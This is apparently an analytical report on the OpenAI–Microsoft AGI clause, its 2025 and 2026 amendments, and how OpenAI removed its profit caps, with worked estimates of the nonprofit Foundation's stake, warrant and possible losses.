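Microsoft accepted the AGI clause partly because few people there expected it to matter. The Information reported that Microsoft executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, reported that some executives did object, because they thought the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Nadella agreed to it anyway because Microsoft was so far behind on AI. Musk testified at the trial that he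 understood the Microsoft deal "would dissolve upon the discovery of AGI" and thought this was probably okay (Robertson, 2026).

Microsoft's access grew with each investment. By the third deal, it had the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could also sell its own. But the 2023 deal does not seem to have given Microsoft any rights to AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on Nadella's testimony, the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, but the 2025 restructuring did. This fits Jin's report that Microsoft was still trying to obtain access after AGI, or to remove the clause, in June 2025.

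### The $100 billion test

The 2023 agreement reportedly changed how the parties would recognise AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

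That figure is close to the sum of the caps in the court record, $105.3 billion ($92 billion for Microsoft and $13.3 billion for the five known first-round investors). The test therefore looks like a condition for repayment. Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI could afford to pay its early backers in full, so the board could not take Microsoft's $10 billion and declare AGI a month later.

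If the threshold followed the caps, it would have risen with the 20% annual increases in Microsoft's cap. After four increases, the total would have been about $204 billion. OpenAI's models could have become much more capable over those four years and still ended up further from meeting the contract's definition of AGI.

A profit test measures sales, costs and competition much more directly than it measures capability. A laboratory could build a system that does nearly all office work and still fail the test, if three rivals had equally good systems and competition drove the price down to cost, leaving no profit. Another laboratory could sell a modest assistant to a billion people and earn $2 a month from each of them after costs, or $24 billion a year. It would pass the test in a little over four years, even if its assistant were worse than most people at most jobs.

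The test does have a practical advantage, because a court can read a set of accounts more easily than it can decide what counts as "most economically valuable work". A verbal definition invites disputes like Musk's 2024 complaint, in which he asked the court to rule on whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and other OpenAI models were AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence (legalpdf, 2024, *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*). The 2026 trial was decided on whether he had sued in time, so it did not answer that question.

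But the reported wording could also have been disputed. It refers to systems with the ability to generate the profits, which might mean forecast profits or profits already earned. Using a forecast would bring back much of the discretion that a financial test is supposed to remove. If only profits already earned counted, OpenAI could delay meeting the AGI definition by spending more on research.

### The expert panel

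By 2025 both companies wanted to change the clause. OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, and Microsoft was relying on technology it could lose access to. According to *The Decoder*'s summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing. Altman said OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or to need so much capital, and that if it had known, "we would have picked a different structure".

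In an agreement announced on 28 October 2025, the companies kept the clause but changed who decided and what would follow. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) set out the main consequences:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
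- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Azure would also remain the only cloud service offering OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

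Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others, which its earlier contract had restricted. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply to the models it built.

The 2025 terms largely reversed the effect of the original 2019 clause, under which AGI would have put OpenAI's most valuable system out of Microsoft's reach. Microsoft would now keep access to that system and lose mainly its revenue share and exclusivity. The research exception was narrow and did not cover model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), model architecture or the code for running the models.

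The companies did not publish a definition of AGI for the panel to use. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. If the panel used the 2019 wording, it would have to decide whether "most" work meant most occupations, hours or wages, whether physical work counted, and whether a system outperforms a human if it does better work at ten times the cost.

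The panel would also need access to OpenAI's unreleased models, since a company could use AGI internally long before selling it. The panel's independence would depend on who chose and paid its members. If each company picked one member and those two picked a third, the third could end up deciding a matter worth billions of dollars.

The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but under the published terms it would act only after OpenAI made one. If OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it, those terms gave the panel, Microsoft and the public no way to start the process. Microsoft would have had little reason to complain, since it would have kept its payments and exclusivity.

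### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not state the definition, so the $100 billion test may still have been in force.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of changes on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a maximum total, and these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

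The companies published neither the percentage nor the ceiling. Quartz (2026) gives a rate of 20%, citing a CNBC source. In May, The Information reported a ceiling of $38 billion. GeekWire and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* both relied on that report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Willison and Foley (2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*) both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. This is clearly right for payments. But the October agreement had also made Microsoft's rights to confidential research depend on the panel's decision, and the April statements do not mention those rights, so that part of the clause may have survived.

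The amendment gave OpenAI Microsoft's formal permission to sell through the clouds of Amazon and Google, with which OpenAI had already made deals. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI and could now offer customers the best models from several companies.

### Why a share of revenue is heavier than a share of profit

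A revenue share is a percentage of sales that the company owes whether or not it makes a profit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft's 20% came from sales of OpenAI products such as ChatGPT subscriptions. The February statement added that the arrangement had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

Suppose a company has sales of $20 billion. The table compares a 20% share of its revenue with a 20% share of its profit, in billions of dollars.

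| Costs before the payment | Profit before the payment | 20% of revenue | Profit after revenue share | 20% of profit | Profit after profit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5 | 4 | −9 | 0 | −5 |
| 17 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

With costs of $25 billion, the company owes nothing under a profit share, but a revenue share raises its loss from $5 billion to $9 billion. It has to cover the extra $4 billion from savings, loans or new investment. If it raises new investment, some of that money in effect goes to the holder of the revenue share. With costs of $17 billion, the revenue share turns a $3 billion profit into a $1 billion loss.

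If the company's profit margin before the payment is *m*, a 20% revenue share takes 0.2 / *m* of its profit. It takes two-fifths of the profit at a 50% margin, four-fifths at 25%, and all of it at 20%.

The revenue share also affects which products are worth selling. If a company owes 20% of its revenue, a service that costs $8 to provide must sell for at least $10 to break even, because $2 of the price goes to the holder of the revenue share. Under a profit share, the break-even price would stay at $8. The revenue share therefore gives the company some reason to avoid low-margin products, even when customers would pay more than the products cost to provide.

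For Microsoft, a claim on OpenAI's sales had advantages over its capped claim on profits. OpenAI could avoid paying distributions by reinvesting the money, but it could not avoid a revenue share that way. Sales are also harder to dispute than profits, which depend on how a company accounts for its costs.

### What the $38 billion ceiling does

At a 20% rate, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reach $38 billion once OpenAI has sold $190 billion of products. After that, OpenAI owes Microsoft no more revenue share, even if payments reach that amount well before the end of 2030.

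Business Chief reports an estimate that the ceiling could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. By that estimate, OpenAI would pay $135 billion without the ceiling, which implies total revenue of $675 billion. The table shows one hypothetical path to that total, in billions of dollars, assuming the count starts in January 2026.

| Year | Revenue | 20% share without a ceiling | Payment with the ceiling |
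|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| 2027 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| 2028 | 120 | 24 | 17 |
| 2029 | 190 | 38 | 0 |
| 2030 | 260 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | 675 | 135 | 38 |

On this path OpenAI would reach the ceiling in September 2028, more than two years before the final date. If its revenue averaged less than $38 billion a year over the five years, it would never reach the ceiling, and the payments would stop after 2030. The payments still rise and fall with sales until they reach the ceiling, so Business Chief is only partly right that the deal turned an open-ended expense into a fixed one.

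The $97 billion saving also depends on the assumption that the panel would not have verified AGI before the end of 2030. Under the October 2025 terms, verification would have ended the revenue share. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have owed only $21 billion on the path above, $17 billion less than the new ceiling. On the revenue share alone, OpenAI therefore gained from the amendment only if the panel would otherwise have verified AGI after OpenAI had sold $190 billion of products.

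The ceiling on Microsoft's revenue share resembles a profit cap, since Microsoft's claim ends once it has received a fixed sum. But OpenAI's profit caps directed any excess to the nonprofit, while money above the revenue-share ceiling stays in the company and benefits all its shareholders.

### Early and late declarations

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained from early verification of AGI and Microsoft from delay. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $70 billion, each month of delay would have been worth about $1.2 billion to Microsoft in revenue-share payments. Early verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

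The two chief executives' public views of AGI fit these interests. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Altman called AGI a "near-term thing". Nadella dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking and said that the real test would be 10% growth in the world economy. Both may have been sincere, and it is reasonable to care about AI's economic effects. But a test based on world growth would also have kept Microsoft's payments going for a long time, since the economy could take years to respond even to a system that everyone agreed was AGI.

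Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in 2026, and The Daily Star cites a report by The Information that the investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, declaring AGI early could bring OpenAI new money as well as reduce what it owed. The Amazon and Microsoft contracts could also use different tests for AGI, so OpenAI might meet Amazon's test before Microsoft's panel confirmed AGI.

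Under the original clause, the nonprofit's board could have benefited from its power to declare AGI without ever declaring it. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that this power could give OpenAI a way out of the contract or leverage in renegotiating it. If Microsoft valued its future access at $50 billion and saw a 10% chance that the board would end that access, it should have been willing to give up as much as $5 billion to remove the clause, even if OpenAI was far from AGI.

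Actually declaring AGI would have been much harder. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and most of its capital. In November 2023 the board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days, after Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff. A board that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best model could have expected a bigger fight. This may help explain why, as Jin reported, some Microsoft executives thought the clause was unenforceable.

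The financial stakes could also interfere with a safety decision. A director who thought a new model too dangerous to sell would have had to make a declaration that might cost Microsoft billions, and Microsoft could have dismissed the warning as a bargaining tactic. Just as seriously, a director might keep quiet about a dangerous model to avoid a fight with the company's largest investor.

### Milestones or fixed dates and sums

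A milestone can help two parties agree when they have very different expectations about whether it will be reached. Suppose OpenAI thought in 2019 that there was a 30% chance of AGI during the contract, while Microsoft thought there was a 1% chance, and both valued access to AGI at $50 billion. Excluding AGI from the licence would cost Microsoft $500 million by its own estimate, but would be worth $15 billion to OpenAI by OpenAI's estimate. Microsoft could accept the exclusion at a low expected cost, and OpenAI could take Microsoft's money without selling the technology it cared about most.

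A milestone can also be tied to an event whose date nobody can predict. If the purpose is to keep AGI out of one company's hands, a licence that runs to a fixed year may end too late. Microsoft's licence through 2032 covers OpenAI's models however capable they become, and the only limit on post-AGI use in the published terms is a brief mention of safety guardrails in the October agreement.

A concession tied to a milestone becomes more expensive as both parties come to expect the milestone. Once Microsoft took AGI seriously, a concession that had cost it almost nothing threatened a large part of its AI business, and both sides had reason to argue about the definition of AGI. By contrast, anyone can check whether 2030 has ended or whether payments have reached $38 billion. Fixed terms also make a company easier for new investors to value, which mattered to OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares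 to the public.

The October 2025 agreement set both a milestone and a final date for research rights, which would end at verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. A final date limits how much either side can gain by disputing the milestone. If three years remain, for example, winning a dispute over AGI can change the length of access by at most three years.

Fixed dates and sums seem clearly better for payments than an AGI milestone. Microsoft's revenue share compensated it for its support, and there is no obvious reason why it should end on the day a panel recognises AGI. The case for a milestone is much stronger when the milestone controls who may use a dangerous technology. It would then need a test of capability instead of profit, and judges with no financial stake in the result.

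## How the cap was removed and what the nonprofit received

OpenAI ended its profit caps on 28 October 2025, when it exchanged the capped claims and the nonprofit's residual claim for ordinary shares. By then, two groups of investors had made more than $26 billion of investment conditional on a change in its structure.

### The investors' conditions

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It reportedly promised the investors that it would become a public benefit corporation within two years. Transformer wrote that if OpenAI failed to do so, it would have to repay the money with 9% interest, or about $7.8 billion after two years.

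The Japanese investment group SoftBank set a tighter deadline when it led the next round in spring 2025. The round could reach $40 billion, but SoftBank could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, a May 2025 article in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, raised the possibility that investors could demand $26.6 billion back. The figure is the 2024 round plus $20 billion, although SoftBank's condition mainly affected money SoftBank had not yet paid. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion in October 2025.

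The threat of repayment was weaker than it looked. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so the stake bought for $6.6 billion could have been worth up to $21 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that investors who had bought in at a valuation of less than $200 billion were unlikely to ask for a refund. However, the $500 billion valuation presumably depended on the restructuring going ahead. SoftBank's condition was harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was counting on the money.

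### OpenAI's reasons

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. He said OpenAI would move to a normal structure in which everyone had stock, and described this as a simplification, not a sale.

OpenAI's old structure was complicated. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) described a company in which employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft were each entitled to different cash flows from future profits. A new investor had to work out what all the others would take first. But wanting a simpler structure does not determine how many shares each party should get. OpenAI could have had one class of ordinary stock and given the nonprofit, for example, 60% of it.

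Altman's point about competition is also an odd reason to remove a cap. If rivals kept OpenAI's profits low, the caps would never take effect and investors would gain nothing from removing them. Lovely concluded that investors still expected very large profits, which slightly overstates the case, because even a small chance of reaching a cap lowers the price an investor will pay. Either way, the caps still had value to the nonprofit.

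OpenAI's other reason was that ordinary stock helps it raise capital and attract and retain staff, according to its description of the new structure. It had also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. That complaint was about control, which the nonprofit kept, so it is weak evidence that the caps themselves were driving investors away.

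Microsoft could block the change, and OpenAI made concessions to get its agreement. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to its announcement of the new partnership terms, and extended Microsoft's licence. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Nolan (2025), in *At long last, OpenAI has restructured into a for-profit company*, reported that the agreement also lifted a limit on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from the 2019 partnership.

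### Setting the nonprofit's share

In autumn 2024, the nonprofit's planned stake was reportedly worth about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the company's value at the time. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

Chan Loui thought the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits, because it had reported no "controlled entities" in a tax filing. That would limit its share of the $157 billion valuation to $78.5 billion. *The Mask Comes Off*, an earlier article by Mowshowitz, suggested that the filing might reflect what was convenient to tell the government and investors. The court record supports his doubts about a fixed limit. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received more than half of all distributions once they passed $538 billion.

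The experts also disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to be compensated for giving up control of the company. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz believed that the law required compensation for everything of value the nonprofit gave up, including control. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, saw no obligation to pay for control separately. According to Obsolete's summary, the *Not for Private Gain* letter argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

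OpenAI avoided part of this dispute in May 2025 by announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman promised the nonprofit a large shareholding, with the amount "supported by independent financial advisors". In September, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the stake would exceed $100 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the accompanying negotiations with Microsoft as painful.

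The final division was as follows. The dollar amount for employees and other investors is 47% of $500 billion.

| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The nonprofit's stake more than tripled in value between the 2024 reports and the final deal, almost entirely because OpenAI's valuation rose. Its share of the company grew only from about 24% to 26%. The nonprofit also kept control, which it would have lost under the 2024 plan.

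### The warrant as a new staged payout

A warrant is a contractual right to buy shares later at a set price. The Foundation's warrant lasts 15 years and pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. According to OpenAI, the higher the share price is above the set price at the end of the 15 years, the more equity the Foundation receives.

If the number of shares stayed constant, a tenfold rise in the share price from October 2025 would bring OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. The share price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued 20% more shares in the meantime, the company would have to be worth $6 trillion for the share price to rise tenfold.

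OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. Suppose that it covers shares equal to 10% of the company and that the Foundation receives its gain in shares instead of paying the set price in cash. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars and do not account for dilution.

| Company's value in October 2040 | Value of the 26% stake | Gain from the warrant | Foundation's total |
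|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 1,170 | 0 | 1,170 |
| 5,500 | 1,430 | 50 | 1,480 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 500 | 3,100 |
| 25,000 | 6,500 | 2,000 | 8,500 |

The Foundation's share works like a waterfall with two tranches, giving it 26 cents of each dollar of value up to $5 trillion and 36 cents of each dollar beyond that. Under the 2023 agreement, it would have received very little of the first $275 billion in distributions and then all of the rest. The new second tranche starts much later and gives the Foundation a much smaller share.

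By OpenAI's description, the warrant depends only on the share price when it expires, so the Foundation would get nothing extra if the shares passed the milestone in 2035 and fell below it by 2040. Large dividends could also keep the share price down, because they take money out of the company. Many warrants adjust the set price for this, but OpenAI has not said whether this one does.

Even the basic terms of the payout are uncertain. The Information reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. A warrant like the one in the table would be worth nothing at exactly that valuation, so the actual terms may be more generous.

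OpenAI says the stake and warrant position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft initially held slightly more shares, so if neither party sells, the Foundation can overtake it only if the warrant pays. If the warrant covers 10% of the company, the Foundation would overtake Microsoft at a company value of about $5.6 trillion. Under the old terms with fixed caps, the nonprofit would have overtaken Microsoft once distributions reached $361 billion.

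### The tax filing and later dilution

The first tax filing since the restructuring shows that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares at the end of 2025, plus rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces the New York Times report on the filing, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same figures. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million.

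The $26.8 billion probably represents the warrant, the only right to further shares that OpenAI has announced. If so, the warrant's size can be roughly estimated with the standard formula for pricing options. At an interest rate of 4.5%, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth about half a share if the price is very volatile (60% a year) and about a fifth of a share if it is less volatile (40%). A warrant worth $26.8 billion would then cover between 10% and 23% of the company. At the upper end, the Foundation would get 49 cents of each dollar of value beyond the milestone, less than half of what the residual would have paid.

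The nonprofit's 26% stake shrinks as a percentage if the company issues new shares to others. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has 100 shares, of which a charity owns 26. If the company sells ten new shares for $50 billion, the charity's stake falls to 23.6%, but the company is now worth $550 billion and the charity's shares are still worth $130 billion. Dilution costs the charity money only if the company sells shares for less than they are worth or wastes what it raises.

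Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5% to about 27% over recent funding rounds, and the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since October 2025 as well. During the May 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so the Foundation's stake would be about 23% if all those assets were shares, or about 20% if they included a warrant worth $26.8 billion. Luciano-Adams still gave 26% that month, which would have been worth $222 billion.

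The Foundation's percentage stake will probably fall again, because any new shares OpenAI sells in a stock market listing would dilute it. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### The old claim against the new one

Once total distributions *D* had reached $275 billion, the old claim with fixed caps would have given the nonprofit everything except the other holders' $268.9 billion, or *D* − 268.9 (in billions of dollars). The new stake gives it 0.26 × *D*. The two are equal when

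*D* = 268.9 / 0.74 ≈ 363

The nonprofit is better off with 26% of all payouts if OpenAI pays out less than $363 billion over its lifetime, but would have done better under the old terms if the total is higher. The escalator raises this break-even point. It would be about $488 billion if Microsoft's caps had doubled and the others had stayed fixed, and about $727 billion if every cap had doubled.

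The next table gives the nonprofit's total in billions of dollars. In the $200 billion row with fixed caps and the rows up to $500 billion with doubled caps, distributions are too small to pay every cap in full, so the old claim depends on the payment order assumed earlier for the 2023 waterfall. The last column excludes the warrant.

| Total distributions | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, every cap doubled | New 26% stake |
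|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 52 |
| 300 | 31 | 5 | 78 |
| 500 | 231 | 10 | 130 |
| 750 | 481 | 212 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 462 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 1,731 | 1,462 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 4,462 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,731 | 9,462 | 2,600 |

The new stake pays the nonprofit at least 13 times as much as the capped structure would have if the total is $200 billion, but little more than a quarter as much if the total is $10 trillion. The latter figure rises to about a third if the company's value also reaches $10 trillion in 2040 and the warrant covers 10% of it.

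Nobody knows how much OpenAI will distribute in total, so the old claim and the new stake should be compared by their average value over the possible outcomes. If there is a 50% chance that it distributes $100 billion, a 40% chance of $500 billion and a 10% chance of $5 trillion, then with fixed caps the old claim is worth $566 billion on average and the new stake $195 billion. But $473 billion of the old claim's value comes from the 10% chance of $5 trillion. If instead every cap has doubled and the total is equally likely to be $100 billion or $500 billion, the old claim is worth $6 billion on average and the new stake $78 billion.

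The comparison leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Timing. The Foundation can sell shares long before OpenAI distributes much profit. At a discount rate of 12%, $130 billion today is worth as much as $712 billion in 15 years, nearly what the old claim would pay from a $1 trillion total. The Foundation could not sell its whole stake at once without lowering the price, though, and shares it sells stop growing for it.
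- Reinvestment. Under the old terms, the nonprofit received only what OpenAI distributed. A shareholder can also profit from reinvested money by selling shares at a higher price.
- Investors who joined after 2023. The $275 billion does not include their claims. The drop in Microsoft's stake suggests that recent rounds took about 17% of the company. If those investors had held an uncapped 17% of all distributions under the old structure, the break-even point would rise from $363 billion to about $471 billion.
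- Control. The table puts no price on it. If the restructuring weakened the nonprofit's control, the 26% also had to pay for that loss.
- The effect on OpenAI's growth. Every row assumes that OpenAI would have distributed the same total under either structure.

The uncertainty about later investors makes it hard to put a single figure on the nonprofit's loss. If OpenAI had been sold for $500 billion in October 2025, fixed caps would have left the nonprofit $231 billion with no later investors to pay, but about $147 billion if those investors took 17% first. The second figure is not far above the $130 billion the nonprofit actually received.

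### The case that the nonprofit lost a fortune

Mowshowitz called the restructuring potentially the "largest theft in human history", and compared praise for the final deal to congratulating someone who had talked a mugger into taking only half their money. He put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones, and thought a plausible case could be made for more than $500 billion. In his view, most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from scenarios in which it makes more than $1 trillion, and the nonprofit's residual claim would have given it nearly all of that money.

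Whether the nonprofit's loss reached $250 billion depends heavily on whether the caps grow. In the earlier example, a company worth $500 billion grows by 12% a year and pays out everything after ten years. With fixed caps, the residual is worth $411 billion today, so the nonprofit loses $281 billion by exchanging it for $130 billion in shares. If Microsoft's $92 billion cap grows by 20% a year, the nonprofit loses $128 billion. If every cap grows, the residual is worthless and the nonprofit gains $130 billion. The example treats the company's growth as certain, and a chance of much greater success would make the residual worth more in every case.

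In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Lovely considered such an outcome, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that. A 26% stake would give the Foundation about $8 trillion, while its old claim would have given it more than $30 trillion. Lovely accepted that these numbers look like fantasy but said OpenAI had helped to create the fantasy by telling the public that AGI could create almost unlimited wealth. Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly", partly because each further dollar of profit would be worth less, though he agreed about where most of the value lay.

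The Midas Project, a group that monitors OpenAI, argued that the public had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to. It rejected OpenAI's description of the Foundation as one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever and suggested that it might be one of the worst performers financially. These descriptions could both be true, because a charity can own $130 billion and still have given up something worth much more to get it.

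Mowshowitz also argued that the exchange was unnecessary for raising money. New investors may have had to receive uncapped shares, but that did not require OpenAI to lift the caps on existing investments. Microsoft had invested its $13 billion on capped terms, without needing the promise of a better return. The argument is convincing about investors in general, but Microsoft had a veto. OpenAI may therefore have had to offer it something, and the dispute is over whether uncapped shares, a longer licence and a $250 billion order were too much.

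A critic interviewed by Transformer said the nonprofit was selling the promise of AGI going well and "shouldn't sell it cheap". OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI has not published a valuation of the residual, so outsiders cannot check the advisers' assumptions about growth, the caps or the later investors.

### The case for the exchange

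Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the main benefit was that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The residual would probably have paid only after OpenAI had become enormously profitable, and a charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI needs money earlier. This argument is particularly strong for anyone who expects AGI to make money less important, because a trillion dollars after AGI might then do less good than a few billion before it.

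The Foundation has so far spent very little of its new wealth. According to the tax filing, it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end holdings. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that Taylor had talked of $1 billion for 2026, which would be 0.6% of those holdings, across disease research, the economic effects of AI, resilience to AI's risks and community programmes. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not bound by the rule that generally requires US private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion. Its shares will also be easier to sell once OpenAI is listed.

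The second argument is that a smaller share of a much larger company can be worth more. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gave an example when discussing an earlier plan to buy out the nonprofit. If awkward governance keeps a company's value at $30 billion when it could be $100 billion, a nonprofit that exchanges the whole company for 40% of the improved one gains $10 billion, because its new share is worth $40 billion.

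For the nonprofit to break even, the restructuring has to increase OpenAI's total distributions. The required increase depends on how well the company would have done without the restructuring. Compared with fixed caps and no later investors, the required increases are as follows.

| Distributions without the restructuring | Distributions needed with it | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $504 billion | 26% |
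| $500 billion | $889 billion | 78% |
| $1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 181% |

An increase of 26% is plausible if OpenAI would otherwise have lost $20 billion from SoftBank and struggled to raise more. It is much less plausible that restructuring would nearly triple the payout of a company already set to distribute $1 trillion. Taylor testified that the new structure could attract a broad range of investment, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time". If the new structure mainly prevents failure, the nonprofit gains 26% of the company's value in outcomes where the residual would have been worth nothing.

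Taylor also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds, though this was true of its old claim as well. The new stake gives the nonprofit a much stronger interest in OpenAI's first few hundred billion dollars and a weaker one in everything after that. It also removes much of the financial reward for gambling that a residual claim created, because the nonprofit now bears 26% of any loss.

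The last part of the defence is that the nonprofit kept control, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted. Its power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, not from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the company needs the nonprofit's approval to issue more of this stock, and in most cases to create other shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the board.

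Mowshowitz thought these provisions were about as good as one could hope for after a conversion, and that they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if they lasted. He doubted they would. In his view, giving up financial rights tends to lead to giving up control, and the nonprofit will have to keep defending its position against people with a financial interest in weakening it.

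## Who can enforce a cap

Usually only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and at OpenAI every party whose consent the company needed agreed to end the caps in October 2025. Anyone else who wanted to keep the caps had few other legal routes.

| Party | Power over the cap | Interest in keeping it | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's board | Could refuse to change the contract | The nonprofit owned everything above the caps | The board approved the exchange unanimously |
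| Investors | Microsoft could veto changes | Mostly gained from removal | New investors made their money conditional on a new structure |
| State attorneys general | Could sue to protect charitable assets | No financial interest | California and Delaware set conditions and did not object |
| Donors | Little, unless their gifts created a trust | Depends on the donor | Elon Musk sued and lost because he was too late |
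| The public | Cannot usually sue | Would have benefited from the residual | Campaigners petitioned the attorneys general |

### The nonprofit's board

A charity's directors are less free to give away its property than business owners are to give away theirs. *Not for Private Gain* relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision under which the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Even a deal approved by disinterested directors does not bind the charity if it clearly threatens that purpose or those assets.

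The residual was one of these assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, described the nonprofit's charitable assets as principally its "capped and residual equity stakes". The board therefore could not simply give the residual away. But a duty to protect an asset does not forbid exchanging it at a fair price, so the security of the caps depended on the directors' judgement of what they were worth.

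The directors were also responsible for a company that constantly needed money, and the investors offering that money wanted a simpler structure. A board in that position can sincerely conclude that giving up the caps serves the mission, so it can't be relied on to enforce a cap even if no director owns shares.

### Investors

An investor can sue a company that breaks their contract, but would normally do so to be paid more. However, capped investors had some interest in enforcing one another's caps. For example, if OpenAI had kept paying Microsoft after it reached its cap, employees and early investors would have lost money they were owed.

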